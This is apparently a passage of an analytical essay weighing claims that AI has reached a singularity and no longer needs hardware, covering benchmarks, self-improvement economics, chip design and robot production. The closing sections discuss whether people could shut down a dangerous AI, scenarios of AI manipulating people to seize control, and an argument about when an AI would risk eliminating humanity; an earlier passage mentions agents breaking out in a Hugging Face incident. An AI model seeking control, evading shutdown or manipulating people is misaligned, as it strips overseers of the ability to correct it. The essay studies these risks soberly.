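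One such threshold is technological growth that accelerates beyond human control. Marcus argues that we can still shut the systems off and that greed is the main reason we don't. He adds that a person at OpenAI started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and that a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, similarly blames poor network security and sees no evidence of superintelligence in the incident.

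These replies work against a singularity defined by loss of control, but not against the other definitions. Good's ultraintelligent machine would still be ultraintelligent if people could confine it and switch it off, and Good hoped it would be docile enough to tell us how to control it. We can also infer little about how capable the agents were from the weak security, since even unskilled agents could have got past it.

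Marcus also points out that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring people again. This is evidence against the idea that AI can already do most jobs as well and as cheaply as people. But companies hire for many reasons, and even an AI that surpassed every expert could cost more per hour than a clerk.

Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but says that present AI lacks continual learning. He compares it to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This limitation slows self-improvement, because a model's weights stay fixed while people use it and each improvement has to wait for new training. But AI can still improve across generations if each model helps to build the next one.

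Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object to comparing humans and machines, arguing that there is "no single ladder" that both are climbing, since AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This is a good objection to treating a high score in mathematics as a measure of general intelligence. It is weaker against Good's definition, which doesn't depend on a single scale because it requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

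The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks we could recognise the singularity only in hindsight. He says that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is no evidence that we are. Altman makes almost the same remark about the curve in his essay, but takes it to mean that living through the singularity will feel manageable. Seth's point is stronger, because people who are not in a singularity would also feel that they were at a critical moment.

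### Better than every expert?

By Good's definition, and by the main part of Vinge's, the threshold is crossed only when a machine surpasses people at intellectual work in general. The evidence is fairly clear that none does. Marcus made a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage about ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. By Marcus's own count, AI could do no more than two of the ten.

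He made that count before November, and he is not a neutral judge. Someone more impressed by the Riemann proof might add a third item, although a human mathematician also worked on it. But Good's machine would have to manage all ten and much more. Zvi, who is very excited about the mathematics, writes in the same issue of his newsletter that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing. If the newest models are still poor at one of the most common kinds of intellectual work, we don't need to settle the borderline cases.

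Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, replied to Musk that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have cars that can drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Driving is partly a physical skill, so failing at it doesn't strictly count against Good's definition. How quickly teenagers learn to drive is a stronger objection, since learning a new task from little experience is surely part of intelligence.

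Individual tests are a less reliable basis for scepticism, because AI keeps passing them. Live Science cites ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test whether an AI can work out unfamiliar rules. In July 2026, the best model scored 30.2% on the latest version, while people score close to 100%. By early September, within six weeks of that result, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had measured 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software, and 99.9% with extra features that OpenAI had designed for long tasks.

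### Has progress sped up?

The claim is easier to defend if the singularity just means faster progress. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since climbed by roughly 14 or 15 points a year. The index therefore shows one increase in speed followed by a fairly steady rate, whereas in a runaway process the rate would keep increasing.

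METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI completes half the time, has also grown faster in recent years. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers longer values unreliable with its present tasks. The horizon may have kept doubling every four months, or every two, but the test can't distinguish between these rates, so it would miss an explosion that began beyond 16 hours.

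Developers could provide other evidence, such as their models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Zvi reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity during their main training and asked other companies to do the same. OpenAI proposed using such figures to set the pace of AI development. These figures would avoid METR's ceiling, but a model that predicts text better isn't necessarily better at research.

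All these measures also combine the effects of AI research tools with those of more chips, money and staff. As Burtsev points out, progress can be fast even if improvements in AI don't multiply. Finding out whether AI is driving its own progress requires looking at the research itself.

### How much AI research does AI do?

The most quoted figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article about that report, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released an early version of its coding tool in 2025. The amount of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

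These are large changes, but an engineer can use AI to write eight times as many lines of code and get much less than eight times as much done, especially if some of the code is tests or tools that nobody would otherwise have written. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey gave figures between 1.4 and 2. Both groups were judging their own work. In a controlled study that METR ran in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

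Anthropic tested Claude's judgement by comparing its decisions with those of the company's researchers at points where a project could go in different directions. Claude models released in 2025 did better about half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share could still be small. It must have started at 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%, and if it started at 0.05%, it reached only 5%.

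The companies made all these measurements themselves, which calls for caution but not dismissal, since nobody outside has the data. But Anthropic doesn't describe the loop as complete. It writes that an AI able to build itself "would be a major development", and that full self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

An outside test by METR gave less impressive results. It was based on a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that a further gain of one percent took about 16 hours of human work and cost around $2,500. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for a gain of about four percent, but the models made only small contributions.

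The contest was a hard case for AI because people had already found so many improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI working on an algorithm to a robot helping to pick apples. The robot can clear the low branches quickly, so the harvest rises sharply on the first day. But if it can't reach any higher, its fast start is a poor guide to how many apples it will pick over the season. Better models may reach higher, as a taller robot would, so the result of one test soon goes out of date.

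### When would AI progress sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists try to combine such evidence into one calculation. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because people use it in incompatible ways. A note by two of the nine (METR, 2026) reports that some people apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully automatic. The first definition is very easy to meet. Crowcroft remarks that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint.

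The economists ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which means that AI speeds up its own progress without more human researchers, more training compute or any other help from outside. It occurs if

r × u × g > 1.

- r is the returns to research effort, as in the model of automated software research: the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort.
- u is the proportion by which research effort increases when AI gains one point on Epoch's index.
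- g is the number of points that AI gains when software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. (The exact factor is the number e, which keeps the formula simple.)

Software efficiency, staff and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so the economists set r to 1. Epoch's data on models and their training compute give g ≈ 6.5 if better software helps as much as more compute. Acceleration therefore sustains itself if u is above 1 ÷ 6.5, which means that each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

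Nobody has measured u directly. The economists estimated it roughly by spreading Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain, which they consider very likely an overestimate, over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4, u comes to about 9% per point, below the 15% needed.

If software becomes twice as efficient, AI gains about 4.5 points. At 9% per point, research effort then rises by a little under 50%. But with r at 1, the next doubling is twice as hard, so effort would have to double to keep the same pace. Progress slows unless people make up the difference, which they have been doing by hiring researchers and buying chips.

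The answer depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho that software efficiency grows tenfold each year, counting all improvements and not only those in a model's initial training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, which would put AI above it. But if the true productivity gain is twofold, the top of the range in METR's survey, u is only about 4% and AI is below the threshold with either value of r. The recent surge in compute for AI coders also means that research effort may be growing faster than the economists assumed, which would lower r again.

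An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. The economists note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so u is probably rising. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. On this definition, the best available estimate is that AI has not crossed the threshold, but the evidence is too weak for confidence.

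Even if AI crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two stages of ten hours each, and AI learns to speed up only the first. A hundredfold speedup would cut the total from 20 hours to just over ten. Another hundredfold speedup would save less than six minutes. The economists call this a growth spurt. Someone who measured AI progress during the spurt would see a dramatic acceleration that would be over a year later.

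They also think that AI progress could accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, especially those where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. That would fit the autumn of 2026 rather well, when AI produced many proofs but still wrote poor prose. The loop needs only abilities useful for AI research, so it could run without much change in the rest of the economy.

A wider loop runs through the economy, where better AI earns money that pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen if AI took over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and finds that a singularity would follow within six years. That level of automation hasn't been reached, since people still do a good part of software research.

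### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

If the singularity is a transformation of the economy, it should eventually appear in ordinary statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) developed tests for a boundary after which improvements in computing and AI would make economic growth accelerate.

In his model, this depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as labour. The research blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, meaning that computers and software replace labour fairly easily. Technology improves at a constant 10% per year, but economic growth accelerates because the improving part makes up a growing share of the economy.

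The shift is slow at first. Suppose computers and software earn 5% of all income and labour earns the rest. With this elasticity, if effective computing grows a thousandfold while labour stays constant, the share going to computers and software rises to about 17%. After a millionfold increase, it is about 45%. The rising share would be visible before growth itself exploded, which is why Nordhaus's tests include shares of income and capital as well as growth rates.

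Nordhaus concluded in the first version of his paper, published in 2015, that the singularity was "not near". According to the blog post, four of his six predictions had failed, with the evidence pointing in the opposite direction. He reached the same conclusion in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the tests each month. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's six signs and dropped the others:

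| Nordhaus's sign | What the lab does with it | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Leaves it out, because up-to-date estimates are hard to make | None |
| Productivity grows faster | Keeps it | No break from recent levels |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Keeps it | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | Leaves it out, because the ratio might fall in the end | None |
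| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Keeps it, with several measures | Mild to strong evidence |
| More growth escapes official statistics | Leaves it out for now, because it is hard to measure | None |

The lab added other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In July 2026, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence" yet.

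The two strong results need not reflect any recent change. For each indicator, the lab uses data up to 2019 to simulate how it might have developed if its underlying level had stayed where it was in 2010, and counts a value in the top 5% of the simulations as strong evidence. An indicator that had been climbing steadily for decades can therefore score as strong, and the lab notes that both of these have continued their old upward trends. The indicators closest to what most people mean by an economic singularity, growth in output and productivity, are among the neutral ones.

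Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, was more optimistic in February 2026, arguing that the productivity gains from AI were finally visible (Fortune, 2026). The government had cut its estimate of new American jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more. The same article quotes a note by the economist Torsten Slok, who saw no sign of AI yet in the figures for employment, productivity and inflation, though he acknowledged that such effects may take time to appear.

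Output per worker can also rise for reasons unrelated to technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that companies often keep too many staff through a disruption and shed them later, which raises output per hour. So even a clear rise in productivity would not be enough to credit AI without further investigation, and a rise of a percentage point or two would still be far below the explosive growth Nordhaus had in mind.

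His tests are good at detecting a singularity that has reached the whole economy, but they could easily miss one that has only begun in a few laboratories. A company could build a superhuman machine without visibly changing that quarter's economic statistics.

### The evidence runs on hardware

Present evidence supports a singularity only if the word means faster progress in AI. No machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and there is no sign yet of explosive economic growth. The evidence doesn't show whether AI progress has begun to sustain itself.

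The people who say that the singularity has arrived cite proofs, code and break-ins, but none of them cite evidence that AI has become independent of hardware. In his essay, Altman assumes that AI will still depend on it. One of the loops he describes is a "compounding infrastructure buildout" in which profits from AI pay for the machines that run it. He expects robots to build chip factories and data centres, and he thinks the cost of intelligence will eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. He also says that AI may help to discover "new computing substrates", which would still be hardware.

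In one of Bauschard's examples, an Anthropic engineer split a 270-digit number into its prime factors with Claude's help. Claude adapted decades-old software, which then ran for ten days on up to 2,048 graphics chips.

The economists' figures also show how much recent progress has relied on hardware. If software efficiency triples in a year, AI gains about seven points on Epoch's index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold per year, which by the same formula adds another nine or ten. The total, 16 or 17 points, is close to the actual rise, and more than half of it comes from extra compute. The Stanford lab expects explosive growth to need a great deal of energy even if AI becomes much more efficient, so it counts a rise in electricity generation as evidence for an economic singularity.

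## Would an AI beyond the threshold need its hardware less?

Even if a singularity has happened, under any definition, someone who says that AI has since evolved beyond its hardware still has to explain how the singularity led to this. They usually assume, without saying so, that a machine so far ahead of us could do almost anything, including eliminating its need for hardware.

### Each half without the other

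A machine that ran in a single building would stop if the grid failed and the backup generators ran out of fuel, even if it surpassed every expert in every field and had already designed three generations of successors. It would still have met Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which covers only what a machine can do while it is running.

One can imagine a world where technology has never advanced faster than it did in 1975, but a pocket calculator's program goes on adding numbers after someone has crushed the calculator. Such a program may well be impossible, but if so, its lack of intelligence isn't the reason, because a superintelligence would need something to run on just as much.

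The other definitions don't connect the two halves either. Burtsev explicitly separates them, arguing that improvements in AI can multiply while a shortage of physical infrastructure limits how much of the resulting ability anyone can use. Kurzweil's definition even includes computation per dollar, which makes better hardware part of the singularity.

Defining the singularity as the moment when AI becomes independent of hardware would make the inference from singularity to independence valid. But showing that the singularity had happened would then require showing that AI had become independent, and brilliant proofs or faster progress would no longer be enough evidence.

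Otherwise, the argument needs an extra premise, such as "a sufficiently intelligent machine can do anything that would be useful to it". That is false in general, because intelligence can't find a way to do something if no way exists. A chess computer that beats every human player still can't checkmate anyone with a lone king, since the rules allow no such position. Likewise, under known physics, no machine can compute without a physical system, however intelligent it is.

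### If nobody can foresee what comes next

A subtler argument is that if people can't predict what happens beyond the singularity, they can't rule out that AI will do without hardware.

But if we know nothing about that future, we also can't rule out that AI will need a thousand times more hardware, or that it will always depend on one type of chip. Ignorance doesn't give us a probability either, because the number would depend on how we listed the options. If the options are "needs hardware" and "needs none", we might assign each 50%. If they are "needs more than now", "needs the same", "needs less" and "needs none", we might assign "needs none" 25%.

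The argument also fits badly with a claim about the present. Perhaps nobody in 2020 could have predicted the AI systems of 2026, but people in 2026 can see that the most capable ones run in data centres and that their owners pay for the chips and the electricity.

The argument is stronger if the threshold is still ahead. Even then, the horizon Vinge describes is mainly a limit on predicting what smarter minds will think and do. Patent examiners can't predict what inventors will send them next year, but they can safely expect that none of it will be a working perpetual motion machine. The evidence for the conservation of energy comes from experiments on heat, motion and electricity, and it doesn't depend on who designs the device.

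Some of today's limits are much more likely to last than others. Silicon chips and huge data centres are products of current engineering, and a forecast that they will still be in use in 2100 would be unreliable. The physical limits on speed and memory are more likely to remain, and the need for something that changes state is more likely still. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to doubt detailed descriptions of far-future computers, but not to doubt that there will be computers.

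### Chips that AI helps to design

A more realistic possibility is that AI will gain control over how people design and make its hardware. In design, this has already begun.

To design a chip, engineers decide what its parts should do and describe the circuits in a specialised language. They test this description in simulation, and software translates it into logic gates. The engineers then arrange the gates, connect them with wires and check the finished layout. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that getting a new chip ready for manufacture costs over $400 million and takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can fix a finished chip with a software update. For the most advanced chips, one set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns, costs more than $30 million.

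Google has used AI for parts of this work for years. AlphaChip learns by trial and reward to arrange the blocks of a chip, and Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that it helped lay out three generations of Google's TPUs. Some outside researchers have disputed how much better its layouts were than those of existing tools.

AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to code and keeps the ones that score well. In 2025, it found unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google DeepMind (2025) said the change would go into a coming TPU after passing checks that the circuit still worked. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called this "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". His phrase describes the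 loop fairly but overstates the AI's contribution, because Google gives one example of a circuit that went into the chip, and a TPU contains a great many.

Newer systems attempt to design a whole chip. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that an agent from the company Verkor took 12 hours to turn a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor into a layout ready for manufacture. The paper compares the processor's performance with that of a cheap Intel chip from 2011.

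By May 2026, an improved version had spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language models. The accelerator compresses the results a model stores as it processes a text. People wrote a page of instructions and supplied an existing software version of the compression method. The agent chose the architecture, wrote the tests, found an error in its own circuit for calculating exponentials, and then fitted the design to a reconfigurable chip. Its work was still limited by the hardware available to it, as it could test the complete design only on texts of 64 tokens because the company had too few servers for simulation.

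*ChipOmni* (2026) describes an agent that turned a written specification into a design for a small computer on a chip, with memory and connections for other devices, without human help after the start. Standard checking tools found no errors in the layout. The design has 224,181 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip. At a few transistors each, that is perhaps one or two million transistors, not counting memory, while Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion. Investors nevertheless expect the gap to close. VKTR (2026) reports that Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to have AI continuously improve its own chips, raised $300 million less than two months after it launched.

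None of this makes AI less dependent on hardware, and it could make some systems more dependent on one type of chip. Verkor's accelerator has a particular compression method built into its circuits, so a model that used a different method would get little benefit from it. Someone also still has to manufacture the chip once the design is finished.

### Robots that build robots

If AI ran the factories too, it could in principle produce its own hardware. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder calculates how fast an economy run this way could grow. Binder assumes that AI can already do all human intellectual work and can therefore control robots. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who earns $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works day and night.

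Binder then uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, building more factories is of limited use because there would be nobody to work in them. If factories could also build robot workers, most of their output could go into more factories and robots. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year.

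Binder's economy would start slowly because there are few robots at first, and electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if those people can learn the remaining jobs, and a former accountant can't quickly replace the few specialists who know how to repair a particular machine.

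Robot production today is tiny by comparison. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity, since few could do much useful work. The scarcest parts are reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so even the entire supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

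Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Making ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. These forecasts assume that people run the factories, so robots that helped build other robots could speed up production later.

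### From quartz to a working data centre

For an AI to keep running without people, machines would have to do all the work of making, powering and maintaining its hardware. Miners dig up quartz, from which chemical plants extract very pure silicon. Other plants melt the silicon, grow it into large crystals and cut these into thin discs called wafers. In a chip factory, lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on each wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the material below, and the factory repeats this for each layer. Workers elsewhere connect the finished chips to memory and install them in a data centre, which needs a power supply and technicians to replace what breaks.

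Every machine in this chain has its own supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used for nearly all the most advanced chips, with parts from thousands of suppliers. Suppose the whole system has 1,000 essential processes, each with a 99.9% chance of running for a year without human help. If failures are independent, the chance that all of them run for the year is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Spare parts and alternative suppliers would improve the odds, but people or machines would have to provide those too.

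Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. In a January 2026 issue of her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she says this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Such an AI would still need hardware, and she counts the chips, the power stations and the robots that maintain them as part of it. It could save some hardware at first by making its software more efficient, but she expects those improvements to run out, after which further growth would take more chips and power.

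The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees about the timing. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10 to 20% chance that it will never happen. In his reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, he found that they spread much more slowly than their early success suggested. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth having, however capable its software is, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger.

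Lee also points to tacit knowledge, know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because automating chip factories is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more useful.

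The number of robots may matter less than whether they could do the work, last for years and be in the right places. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI, and a few years of production at Denain and Rivière's higher rates would supply that many humanoids. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as repairing a cable in a crawl space or dealing with a fault at a mine in Chile.

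In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls a sector "adequate" once machines could produce at least something in it without people, which gives a useful way to track progress. Farming doesn't qualify, because if everyone stopped farming tomorrow, the tractors would stand still and output would fall by 100%. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy but hasn't reached it, and she expects AI to reach it in research before it does in producing its own hardware. Even at the far end of her scale, where people would only get in the way, machines would still need mines, factories and power stations.

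### More efficient software, more chips

So far, AI's demand for hardware has grown along with its abilities. Fortune reported that Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to 26 July 2026, or nearly a billion dollars a day. In Epoch AI's September ranking, the largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to Cotra, AI companies are straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Krishna and colleagues write that memory is in short supply too.

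Each task has become much cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a language model from late 2022, which cost $20 per million tokens, with a better one that cost about $0.04 in early 2025. Part of this 500-fold drop came from cheaper chips and competition between companies. Over the same period, the compute available for running AI grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

Whether efficiency lowers or raises the demand for chips depends on how people respond to lower prices. If software halves the compute for each task and people ask for 50% more tasks, total compute falls to 75% of what it was. If they ask for three times as many, it rises to 150%. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. AI seems to have followed the same pattern, but the figures don't prove that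 efficiency caused the growth in compute. Companies also bought more chips to train larger models, and might have bought even more if each task had stayed expensive.

The pattern could still change. Verkor's accelerator is based on a Google compression method that cuts the memory a model uses for stored results by a factor of 4.3. When Google announced the method, the share prices of leading memory manufacturers reacted, evidently because some investors thought software could change how much memory people would buy. Forward Future's newsletter article *The Bottleneck Migrates* mentions an industry test in which better software got 2.7 times as much work out of the same chips, and accepts that a self-improving loop could repeat this. It still predicts that physical limits will probably hold AI back for several more years.

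Even an intelligence explosion might use more hardware. Forethought measures the possible gains in jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It estimates about four jumps from software, two from better chip technology and two to five from making more chips. On these figures, at least half of the total progress would come from hardware.

### Could people switch it off?

An AI's dependence on hardware matters for catastrophic risk because people might be able to stop a dangerous AI by turning off its machines. Marcus may be right that this is still possible, but stopping a widely copied system also requires the people who run it to act together and accept the losses from shutting it down.

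Every running copy of an AI stops when it loses power. The largest models need groups of accelerators, so they can run in far fewer places than an ordinary program. When one company holds the only copies, it can act quickly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. But switching off the running copies doesn't delete the stored ones. If thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can be sure of finding every file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can start the model again. As software becomes more efficient, more computers will be able to run it.

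Companies and governments in many countries would have to act together to stop such a model everywhere. Binder's argument about robots applies here too. If one state forbids a profitable technology, the business can move to another, and a country that gives it up may fear falling behind a rival that doesn't. But AI needs chips that only a few companies can make and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. A government can find a large data centre much more easily than it can find a file. An agreement between a few countries could therefore cover most of the world's computing power, though it would do less about small models on ordinary computers.

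Governments and companies would also have to want to switch it off. Marcus blames greed, but they might also refuse because hospitals, banks and power grids had come to rely on the model. Shutting it down could then cause serious harm, and the evidence that it was dangerous might be disputed until late. The longer people rely on a system, the more disruptive it is to stop using it. Keeping older systems or manual procedures ready, as hospitals keep generators, would avoid some of that disruption.

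Cotra thinks AI could take control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work, because it might manipulate or force some of them into doing it. She guesses that it would need the cooperation of tens of millions of people today. If automation reduced that number to a few thousand, people's refusal to cooperate would be a much weaker safeguard.

A post by the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the industry that makes its chips and supplies its power. It would be risking its own survival unless it had first tested that it could replace that industry. This gives a careful AI with long-term goals a good reason not to attempt it early. The argument offers less protection against an AI that misjudged its abilities or didn't value its survival, and none against one that was already self-sufficient. A self-sufficient AI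 would still need power, but people might no longer control the supply.
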